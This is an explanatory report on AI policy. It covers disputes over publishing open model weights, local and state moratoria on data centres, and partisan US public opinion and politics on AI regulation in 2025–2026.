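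The comparison works only if defence is about as easy as attack. Opposing lawyers argue before the same judge, whereas someone who spreads a virus needs to succeed only once, and giving everyone else the same AI does not make them immune. Zuckerberg is less certain about biology, but notes that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so.

The dispute also involves a conflict of values that better evidence about viruses would not settle. Some people put accountability first and want an identifiable company that courts can punish. Others put the dispersal of power first and worry that courts and elections could not restrain a company or government that had the only superintelligence.

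### The Llama releases

In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the online forum 4chan. Each approved researcher had received a complete copy, so a single leak was enough to bypass Meta's vetting. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks.

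Meta responded by becoming more open, publishing Llama 2 in July 2023 and letting most companies use it for free. That September, Holly Elmore and other campaigners protested outside Meta's San Francisco office against what they called "irreversible proliferation". No catastrophe followed, which is some evidence against the most urgent warnings, but the 2023 models were too weak to show what publishing a much more capable one would do.

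In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), published alongside Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg openly explained how releasing weights served Meta's interests. Meta did not sell access to its models, so giving them away cost it little revenue, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system. In the same months, open weights became a main point of dispute over California's SB 1047.

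In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some linked to the military, had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it in China. Days later, the company gave American defence agencies permission to use Llama.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra harm that releasing a model's weights would cause, compared with what people can already do using closed models, existing open models or ordinary tools such as search engines. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first names a specific threat, then asks how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk and considers how hard it would be to defend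 against any added risk. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose, as an invented example, that criminal gangs carry out 10 successful cyberattacks of some kind a year, and would carry out 12 if a company published its model's weights. The marginal risk of publishing is the two extra attacks a year. Critics would exaggerate that risk if they blamed the model for all 12, but the company would be wrong to dismiss it on the grounds that such attacks happen anyway.

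Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier research on misuse and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also found that some researchers disagreed because they had examined different steps in assessing risk. One team might show that a model gives dangerous instructions, while another points out that the same instructions are in a library. Both can be right, and they can use the framework to see what to measure next.

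But the answer depends heavily on what a model is compared with. If there are 10 attacks a year and five companies in turn publish models that each add two, each company can truthfully call its own contribution small, although the total has doubled to 20. People who agree on the marginal risk can still disagree about how many extra attacks are worth accepting for cheaper software and better research. If the evidence is poor, someone must also decide whether developers have to prove that publication is safe or critics have to prove that it is dangerous.

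President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published it in July 2024. Using marginal risk as its standard, the agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

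The recommendation to monitor models left the burden of proof on the critics. A restriction based on speculation would certainly have hurt researchers and small firms, so the recommendation was reasonable for the models of 2024. But if officials discover that a published model is dangerous, they cannot undo its release and can restrict only later models.

### How Chinese models changed the coalitions

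President Trump's administration also left weights unrestricted, but for different reasons. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models partly for their "geostrategic value", since businesses and universities around the world might build on them. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish.

Six months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model. People had usually cited competition with China as a reason to keep American weights private, but now they could also cite it as a reason to publish, because developers who could not get American weights would use Chinese ones. Within weeks, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" over open models.

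OpenAI released its open models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. The resulting model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, at most slightly better than existing open models. This was a serious attempt to measure marginal risk, but OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release.

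The time closed models give defenders depends on how far open models lag behind. In November 2024 Epoch put the lag at about a year, with estimates from 5 to 22 months depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index that combined many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. The methods differ, so the lag did not necessarily shrink by nine months. David Bellamy's 2026 estimate of six months for his own institute's model falls between the two. An average can also mislead, because an open model may be far behind at writing software but close to the best at some dangerous task.

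In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that rivalled leading American systems, and some US officials considered stopping American companies from using Chinese open models. Companies quickly objected. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that more than 200 start-ups wrote to the administration on 22 July, warning that restrictions could create a monopoly. Twenty-five companies then signed an open letter, reprinted by IT-Online, that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, championed. The list grew to 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google, even though both keep their best models closed.

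Anthropic did not sign the letter, but Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights. According to The Indian Express's *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models but still won't sign Nvidia CEO's letter*, he wanted stricter controls on chips, action against companies that copy models on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit if tests slowed the release of free ones.

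Accusations of wanting a ban made the remaining disagreement sound wider than it was. Huang's co-signers argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei replied that in biology, an attacker might soon be able to turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defences would take years to put in place. Both claims could be true, since the first is mainly about software and the second is about disease.

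The attack on Hugging Face that summer gave supporters of openness their best example. The safeguards on a commercial model prevented the company from using it to respond, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, instead. But a closed model might have worked just as well if its supplier had recognised the company as a legitimate defender, so the example shows that defenders need access, not necessarily that everyone does.

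On 4 August the White House told developers that it would leave open models out of its voluntary safety tests. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* called this a setback for Amodei. The exemption meant that the models with the fewest controls after release would also get the least official scrutiny beforehand. It covered American models as well as Chinese ones, which the government could hardly compel companies to submit. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that officials might still review an exempt model if its capabilities jumped. A review would come too late if the developer had already published the model.

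Meta, meanwhile, had changed its position again. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, reported Zuckerberg's concern about the risks of superintelligence, and Meta's next generation of models was more closed. On 10 August 2026, with Chinese companies leading in open models, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. Zuckerberg asked for fewer restrictions on training data and defended distillation, in which developers use a large model's output to train a smaller one. Meta had made Glimmer this way, as Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC* notes. Meta's interests may explain these changes better than its values do, since openness helps a company more when it is trying to catch up than when it expects to lead.

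In October China's government also proposed export controls on advanced AI, with a public consultation until 15 November. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists criteria that include 10^26 operations of training compute, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models. Foreigners could still use many Chinese models online but might not be able to download the best ones. Countries that had adopted open weights for independence would keep their existing copies but would need Beijing's permission for newer ones.

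American restrictions would also face a legal problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections either way.

### Partial release as a bargain

In a staged release, a developer publishes weaker versions of a model first and watches for misuse before releasing stronger ones. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months. This gives researchers and small firms something to work with early, and the developer learns from each step. It does not satisfy people who want to prevent irreversible harm, because the final release is as permanent as a sudden one. Others may also release a similar model first, as two graduate students did when they built and released their own version of the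 largest GPT-2 before OpenAI published it.

Meta's releases in 2026 followed a similar order, though Meta did not describe this as a safety measure. Two months after Glimmer, it published a far larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model as having 816 billion parameters and extra safety training. Meta judged that the model met the company's own thresholds for release, and promised a full evaluation report later. It also planned to let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model, champions open-weight push*. This would add some accountability, but the directors answer to Meta's shareholders, not to people whom a misused model might harm.

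A developer can also delay publication until defences are ready. Suppose publishing a model brings benefits worth 1 a month, but there is a 5% chance that it has a flaw that would cause harm worth 200. If testers need six months to find the flaw, waiting forgoes benefits worth about 6 and avoids an expected loss of 10. But if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the delay loses the developer users without preventing the harm. Zuckerberg proposed a way to shorten the delay, in which laboratories give the government partly trained models so that engineers can start repairing critical systems early.

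Delaying release serves security agencies, as well as companies that need time to fix their software. A few months might be enough to fix software, but not to build biological defences that take years. Supporters of openness would still object that a government and a few large companies get the best tools first and decide when everyone else is ready.

With vetted access, the developer keeps the weights and gives approved users capabilities it denies to others. Anthropic limited its Mythos model in this way in April 2026, after finding that it was very good at discovering software flaws. Approved defenders get a powerful tool, closed laboratories keep their income, and the developer can investigate misuse and cut off those responsible. But vetted access does nothing for national independence, because a foreign hospital would need an American company's approval, which that company or its government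 could withdraw. Scientists who want to study the model's parameters would usually gain nothing.

Some developers remove dangerous abilities from a model before releasing its weights. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reported in December 2026 that Alibaba and Tencent had released models with less ability to attack computer systems. Most businesses still get the open model they want, but defenders may lose abilities they need, since finding a flaw helps people repair it as well as exploit it. This approach also works only if the removed abilities are hard to restore. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for small models. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than other safeguards had withstood, but could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a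 question.

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a trade between antitrust policy and the release of model weights. Leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving them this protection if they promise to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be good enough to compete with China's, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' trade secrets. The institute believes such models exist but admits that the range is narrow. A shorter lag behind the frontier would make it narrower, because a more advanced model would be more likely to fail the evaluation or reveal trade secrets.

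DeepSeek adopted a conditional commitment of its own on 3 December 2026. It said it would continue to publish weights, but would decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to let people download it. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will test models meant for download without the protections it uses online. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

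*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes how DeepSeek will classify models in each of these areas. If a model is weaker than the best existing open model, DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary safety tests. A model that matches or exceeds the best open one needs further analysis and approval from an ethics committee. If it also matches the best closed models, DeepSeek will publish it only if the tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

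The policy meets customers' interest in a continued supply of open models and gives DeepSeek a reason to refuse a dangerous release without abandoning openness. But the committee's members come from the company's own departments, and outside experts join only when necessary, so people who want accountability must trust DeepSeek's judgement. The policy also shares a weakness with marginal risk, because whenever any company publishes a more dangerous model, the standard set by the best open model rises and DeepSeek can publish more with only ordinary tests.

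## Local fights over data centres

Building a data centre, unlike publishing a model's weights, requires local approval. Data centres are buildings full of networked computers, and developers train and run frontier models in the largest ones. Each needs land, a great deal of electricity and usually some water, and in the United States local and state authorities control most of the permissions. This gave ordinary voters a way to limit computing power while Congress was still arguing about AI.

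### Who decides

Councils and county commissions control zoning and land-use permits. In DeKalb County, Georgia, for example, a developer had to ask commissioners for a special permit to build a million-square-foot data centre, according to CBS News' *DeKalb leaders extend data center moratorium to June*. State commissions usually approve electricity tariffs, which determine what share of the cost of new power lines households pay. Grid operators decide when a large user may connect. A project can fail at any of these stages. Residents can speak at the hearings, an opportunity they don't have with AI training runs.

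Many voters want decisions about data centres to stay with state and local government. In a May 2026 poll by Napolitan News (2026), 37% wanted their state to decide how data centres are regulated and licensed, 30% preferred local government, and only 25% preferred the federal government.

Gradient Flow, a newsletter on AI, notes that people near a data centre live with the noise and construction while the benefits go to distant users and companies. It also warns that if a town refuses a data centre, the developer may build it elsewhere. Local refusals therefore reduce the total supply of computing power only if many places refuse, or if building elsewhere takes longer and costs more.

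### Local and state moratoria

TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centres, a count it took from the climate news outlet Heatmap. In September 2026 the town of Nottingham, New Hampshire, voted 1,335 to 143 for a 12-month moratorium (a temporary halt to approvals or construction). In NHPR's *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers* (2026), a couple who support opposite parties said they agreed on the moratorium.

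Many of these measures still allow some building. Minneapolis stopped only data centres larger than 350,000 square feet, for six months. Durham County, North Carolina, adopted a nine-month moratorium in August that exempts sites under 100,000 square feet if they recycle their cooling water and use no diesel generators. WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026) reports that the only commissioner to vote against it did so because she opposed the exemption. Another commissioner doubted that the county could check how much electricity a data centre used.

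Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium because it had no exemption for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its mill (Broadband Breakfast, *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers*, 2026). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause in her state.

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that the most common approach was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. Such a cap allows ordinary data centres but blocks the huge sites that AI developers want. It works much like a compute threshold, and critics similarly complain that the number has no clear technical basis.

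### The national moratorium bill

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine Democratic cosponsors. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of data centres used for AI at scale, and of other sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI.

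Under the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the halt would last until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, protected workers from displacement and shared the industry's wealth with the public. Future data centres could not raise consumers' bills or receive subsidies, and affected communities could reject them. The United States would also stop exporting chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

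Most local moratoria concern land, water and power, but this bill would use a halt on construction as leverage over AI policy itself. At present, construction continues if Congress cannot agree on an AI law. Under the bill it would stop, which would give companies a strong reason to want an agreement. They would have an equally strong reason to defeat the bill, because anyone who wanted a permanent halt could get one by blocking every later AI law. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WRTV, judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

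### The Texas pause

Texas went further than most states, although its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had welcomed the industry. On 3 August 2026 he ordered regulators to audit data centres' use of power and water before connecting new ones to the grid. By then, large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres, according to TPR's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT (2026), which runs most of the Texas grid, barred data centres and cryptocurrency facilities of 75 megawatts or more from switching on. It also postponed its first study of how much power each applicant could have.

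The pause covered less than its name implied. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that the pause excluded sites with their own power plants. Sites of 25 to 75 megawatts only had to answer a survey. ERCOT had already planned to check whether projects were ready to build, and Abbott's order mainly moved that check ahead of the study. Abbott soon praised Google and Meta for promising to limit their effects on nearby communities, but it was unclear how the state would enforce those promises.

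A second order, on 21 September, stopped environmental permits for data centres. The state began issuing these again on 16 November, and SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion project. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that, as of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections, although some people took the return of permits to mean that the whole freeze was over.

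By early December, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered its more than 250 questions. ERCOT then asked the developers of over 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, but only six projects had agreed by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Regulators had learned a good deal, but residents would mostly see totals. ERCOT's findings were due on 10 December and would be discussed a week later. Whatever they contained, Abbott's elected successor, Gina Hinojosa, had promised a moratorium of her own.

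### Opinion by party

Democrats oppose data centres more than Republicans do, but the size of the majority depends on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports the largest survey in the table, of 10,548 adults. The table also uses figures from the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, Penta Group's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026), OPB (2026) and TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026).

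| View, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area | 68% | 54% | Pew Research Center |
| Oppose one within three miles of home* | 53% | 33% | Washington Examiner |
| Support a national moratorium | 66% | 55% | Penta Group |
| Support a temporary block on construction (Oregon only) | 77% | 51% | OPB |
| Oppose building AI data centres in the US* | 75% | 47% | TechRadar |

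*By 2024 presidential vote.

People are more positive if they first hear what a data centre does. After Napolitan News gave respondents a simple description, 60% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats favoured having one in their community. Limits are more popular than a ban. In the last poll in the table, by The New York Times and Siena University, 56% of likely voters favoured limits on AI data centres and 38% favoured a total ban on building more.

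Republicans and Democrats both became more critical of data centres during 2026. Between January and August, the share who thought data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 31% to 47% among Republicans and from 50% to 62% among Democrats, so the gap narrowed by four points. The gap on home energy costs widened by three points. These changes do not amount to divergence, and there is little sign of sorting. Some of the change came from people who had only just heard of data centres, since the share who had never heard of them fell from 25% to 12%. Republicans also grew more critical while President Trump was promoting data centres, so they were not simply following his cue.

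### What money and design can fix

The complaint about electricity bills has some basis. Cornell University researchers found that in 2025 rising energy costs associated with AI data centres fell hardest on poorer, rural households, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. Regulators can respond by charging developers. In November, staff at the Texas utility commission proposed a standard contract requiring large users to pay the full cost of the facilities that connect them to the grid.

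Design can reduce the other nuisances. A commission in Fort Worth recommended noise limits, zoning to protect homes and cooling systems that do not evaporate water. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer quoted in Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, called data centres' water use "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". A town therefore needs figures for the specific site.

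Tax revenue can make a data centre attractive to a town. Gradient Flow reports that Microsoft was expected to pay Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, about $19.6 million in property tax in 2026, or about $700 for each of its roughly 28,000 residents. Construction also provides hundreds of well-paid jobs, though few of them last once the site is running.

Better terms do less to satisfy people who distrust the companies or dislike AI. In the New York Times and Siena poll, 32% named water or the environment as their biggest concern, 21% local communities and resources, and 9% jobs and the local economy. Money or design might address these concerns, which made up about three in five answers. Another 18% cited a general distrust or dislike of AI, and 10% cited its regulation.

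That is probably an overestimate. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that only 8% of the opponents surveyed by Milltown Partners, a firm that advises AI laboratories, knew of a data centre near them. In CBS News' November exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community. Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues found that people with moral objections to AI usually gave practical reasons, and people who talk about water may sometimes be doing the same.

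Secrecy has made distrust worse. Some companies had local officials sign agreements not to name the developer or say how much power it needed. According to Gradient Flow, this was often habit rather than conspiracy, but residents who learned the facts from contractors assumed the worst. In a July poll for the advocacy group ARI, 80% of voters wanted companies' deals with communities disclosed. Disclosure would require little of developers. A binding local vote would address the complaint about lost control, but developers would have to accept that they might lose.

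### A settlement in Michigan and a withdrawal in Colorado

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning land for a data centre that would serve OpenAI and Oracle. Residents wanted to keep the farmland and worried about their wells, the noise and their electricity bills. The developer, Related Digital, sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land.

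The board settled in October. Related Digital agreed to recycle its cooling water, limit noise at the boundary to 55 decibels and pay about $14 million: $8 million for local fire departments, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund. In December state regulators approved the electricity contracts without the full hearing that Michigan's attorney general had wanted.

The settlement met several practical complaints and let the project go ahead, although most of the residents who spoke up had asked for no data centre. No one can test its limits on noise and water until the computers are running. Before the lawsuit, the township's alternative to a deal was open farmland, but afterwards it was an expensive case that the township might lose, leaving it with the data centre and weaker conditions. Gradient Flow describes the same sequence in a township it does not name,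 and argues that people learn from such victories that a rich company can override a democratic vote.

In Aurora, Colorado, Vantage Data Centers planned a 500-megawatt site called Trident near a residential neighbourhood. Residents objected to its location and its demand for water and power. The company stood to receive up to $39 million in city tax rebates, rather than pay the community. The council rejected a six-month moratorium in August and an indefinite one in October, although the mayor, Mike Coffman, had begun to doubt that the city's rules were adequate.

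On 23 November Coffman announced that Vantage had abandoned Trident, and the council voted unanimously for a moratorium until 30 September 2027, or until it adopts new rules. The moratorium leaves undeveloped land in the east of the city open to data centres, which could allow a compromise over location. But Microsoft applied to build a 385,000-square-foot data centre nearby only hours before the moratorium took effect, as Out Front Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026) reports. One resident complained that fighting "plot of land by plot of land" was not working.

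Two cases cannot show why one project survived and the other did not. The opponents' resources may have mattered, since Aurora has about 400,000 people and Saline Township has a few thousand. Neither outcome shows that residents changed their minds about data centres.

### Threats and arrests

A few disputes have led to arrests, violence or bans from council meetings. Police arrested three people at a council meeting about a data centre in Port Washington, Wisconsin, in December 2025. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Nobody was hurt. CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* reports that Memphis barred a handful of people from council meetings after protests in October, until a federal judge lifted the ban. Such incidents are rare compared with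 ordinary campaigning. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) reports that a website tracking the opposition counted at least 268 local groups in 37 states.

### Can compensation backfire?

The best-known evidence that offering to pay a community can reduce its support for a facility comes from Switzerland. In 1993 the village of Wolfenschiessen was a possible site for low- and medium-level nuclear waste. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, describes interviews with 305 residents, of whom 50.8% said they would accept the facility. When the interviewers asked the same people to suppose that the Swiss parliament had also decided to pay every resident $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 a year, support fell to 24.6%.

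The size of the payment made no clear difference. When interviewers offered more money to those who had refused, only one person changed their mind. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many villagers had been willing to accept the waste as a civic duty, and that the offer of payment led them to see it as a sale instead. Economists call this effect "motivation crowding-out".

The study has weaknesses. The fall might partly reflect the order of the questions, because everyone answered the one without money first. The payments were also hypothetical, and people may refuse imaginary money to look principled. Offering money can also make a project seem dangerous. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this and found that few residents made the connection, but Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole showed in a 2003 model how a reward can lead people to infer that a task is unpleasant. Wolfenschiessen voted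 to accept the site in 1994, when compensation was on offer, but voters in the surrounding canton blocked it in 1995 and 2002.

Polls on data centres have mostly found the opposite. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant 2026) reports that AI companies can weaken support for statewide moratoria by promising to cover related electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm. But these are promises to prevent or repair damage, which differs from paying people to consent to it. Gradient Flow argues that larger payments do arouse suspicion because they look like an attempt to buy approval, though this is a commentator's observation rather than a measurement.

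Data centres may also have less goodwill for payments to crowd out. Half the Swiss villagers would have accepted the waste without payment, and the country had to put it somewhere. Few Americans feel a duty to host a data centre, and only 4% of voters in Heatmap's August poll strongly supported having one nearby. Researchers could test the effect of payment better by describing the same project to randomly chosen groups of residents. The first group would hear of no payment, the second that the company would cover all its costs to the grid, and the third that each household would also receive cash. If support were highest in the second group and lowest in the third, developers would win more support by covering grid costs without offering households cash.

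## American parties, campaign money and the 2026 elections

Opposition to data centres has mostly crossed party lines. AI policy as a whole could still split along party lines, as climate policy did, if each party adopts a clear position and its voters follow. State legislatures showed early signs of how this could happen. In 2026, AI companies and investors spent heavily on both sides of an election.

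### Early disputes in state legislatures

In *How new issues become polarized*, Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff studied state politics from 2019 to 2022, before either party had a settled position on AI. They emailed 7,355 state legislators and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also followed the debates over AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

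The legislators surveyed mostly agreed that there was a problem. 65% thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed more about remedies, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. They also disagreed about particular uses, such as policing, where 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

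The three researchers describe four partisan triggers, which are features of a debate that can lead legislators to fall back on party loyalties.

| Trigger | Helped the parties agree | Helped divide them |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | Secrecy about how a system works | Racial bias |
| Policy tool | Telling people about the AI and asking their consent | Duties to test systems or report data on race |
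| Who takes part | Academic witnesses | Industry on one side, civil rights groups on the other |
| Policy field | Government use of technology in general | Criminal justice or insurance |

The last trigger is subsystem shopping, which means presenting a proposal as part of whichever policy field will let it pass most easily. Political scientists use "policy subsystem" to mean the legislators, agencies, lobbyists and familiar arguments that surround a field such as policing. AI could belong to many of these fields.

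Idaho's HB 118, passed in 2019, for example, dealt with software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. One legislator denied that such bias existed, and a speaker for defence lawyers said the existing bail system's unfairness was a more pressing problem. The bill's Republican sponsor then stressed instead that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over algorithms in Idaho's Medicaid programme, which made the bill seem less about crime and more about how government uses software. Legislators dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the public's right to inspect it, and passed the bill unanimously.

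Commercial interests also helped. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, was central to drafting the bill. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and the software made such releases easier. People worried about racial bias got less than they had asked for. The researchers warn that such agreements may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which one party accepts a weak rule as a first step and the other accepts it to prevent a stronger one.

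In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance passed on a party-line vote, but a 2022 bill on facial recognition won some Republican support. The second bill covered schools as well as the police, and six academics testified for it. It also faced a less organised industry. The bills differed in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered most.

The survey is also weak evidence about legislators in general. Only about 2% of those contacted replied, and none of the respondents were from California or Texas. Roughly 43 were Democrats, and Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The case studies covered only bills that became law, so they missed any that partisan conflict had blocked. The survey ended months before ChatGPT was released, and the researchers think the opportunity for agreement has narrowed since then, partly because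 AI developers now coordinate their lobbying more.

### What the polls show

More recent polls break down the public's views on AI by party. Anderson and Bishop describe two Pew Research Center surveys in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* covers 1,330 citizens. Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2026) and an earlier Fox News report each cover about 1,000 registered voters. Axios publishes the Harris Poll's annual ranking of companies' reputations.

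| Date | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | 18 | Anderson and Bishop |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 | Anderson and Bishop |
| February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
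| February–March 2026 | Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | 73% | 8% | 65 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| April 2026 | Unfavourable opinion of AI | 61% | At most 47% | At least 14 | Fox News |
| May 2026 | Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 | Balara |
| May 2026 | The US should coordinate with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 | Balara |
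| 2024 and 2026 | OpenAI's reputation score | Lower | Higher | 1, then 12 | Axios |

Much of the variation comes from how the questions are worded. Few people object to protecting the public, so Democrats and Republicans answer that question alike. Party loyalty widens the gap when a question names Harris and Trump, and it probably also affected answers about trust in the United States, since Pew asked that question two months after Trump returned to office. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union to regulate AI (54%) than their own country, while 33% of Republicans trusted the EU.

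Poll results also depend on which answers voters are offered. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News survey of 1,000 voters from around the start of March. According to Particle.news' *NBC Poll*, 20% said Republicans dealt with AI better and 19% said Democrats did, while 33% chose neither party and 24% said the two were about the same. In Fox News' April poll, 51% chose Democrats and 46% Republicans. Both polls put the parties almost level, but only NBC's shows that most voters had no preference.

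Most of the gaps in the table come from single polls, so the best evidence of partisan sorting is the widening gap in OpenAI's reputation. The gaps for Nvidia and Meta also widened, but Anthropic's was only 1 point. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some people may therefore be judging AI companies by their relations with the president, although Anthropic's support for regulation could also explain its standing among Democrats.

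The parties' convergence on Pew's question about concern over AI may not have lasted. Between 2023 and June 2025, the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats. If both trends continued, Democrats would since have become clearly the more worried party. The Fox News result from April 2026 is consistent with this, but Fox asked a different question.

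Americans overall have become more concerned about AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in a year.

### Divisions inside the parties

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides Republicans into three camps. The sceptics, many of them religious or populist, worry about workers, families and the power of large technology companies. They include Senator Josh Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. The techno-optimists want rapid development and federal preemption of state laws, because they expect AI to cure diseases and increase growth, and fear that delay would let China win. They are the smallest camp but have money and strong influence in the administration. They include the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, Trump's former AI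 czar.

Most elected Republicans are somewhere between these camps. They favour business and dislike regulation, but will support inexpensive concessions, such as making data centres pay more for power. People within the same camp also disagree on some questions. Sacks, for example, supports selling advanced chips to China, while some other supporters of the AI industry oppose it. Even a popular governor cannot always win over his own side. DeSantis's proposed "AI bill of rights" failed in Florida in 2026 (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

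Democrats disagree about how hostile to be towards the AI industry. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, wants protection from "AI billionaires" to be a top priority. Jimmy Panetta of California has concerns about AI but says federal law must preserve American innovation and competitiveness. Ben McAdams of Utah hopes AI might cure cancer and fears it could "destroy our kids", so he wants federal guardrails. Panetta and McAdams both benefited from campaign spending by opponents of strict regulation.

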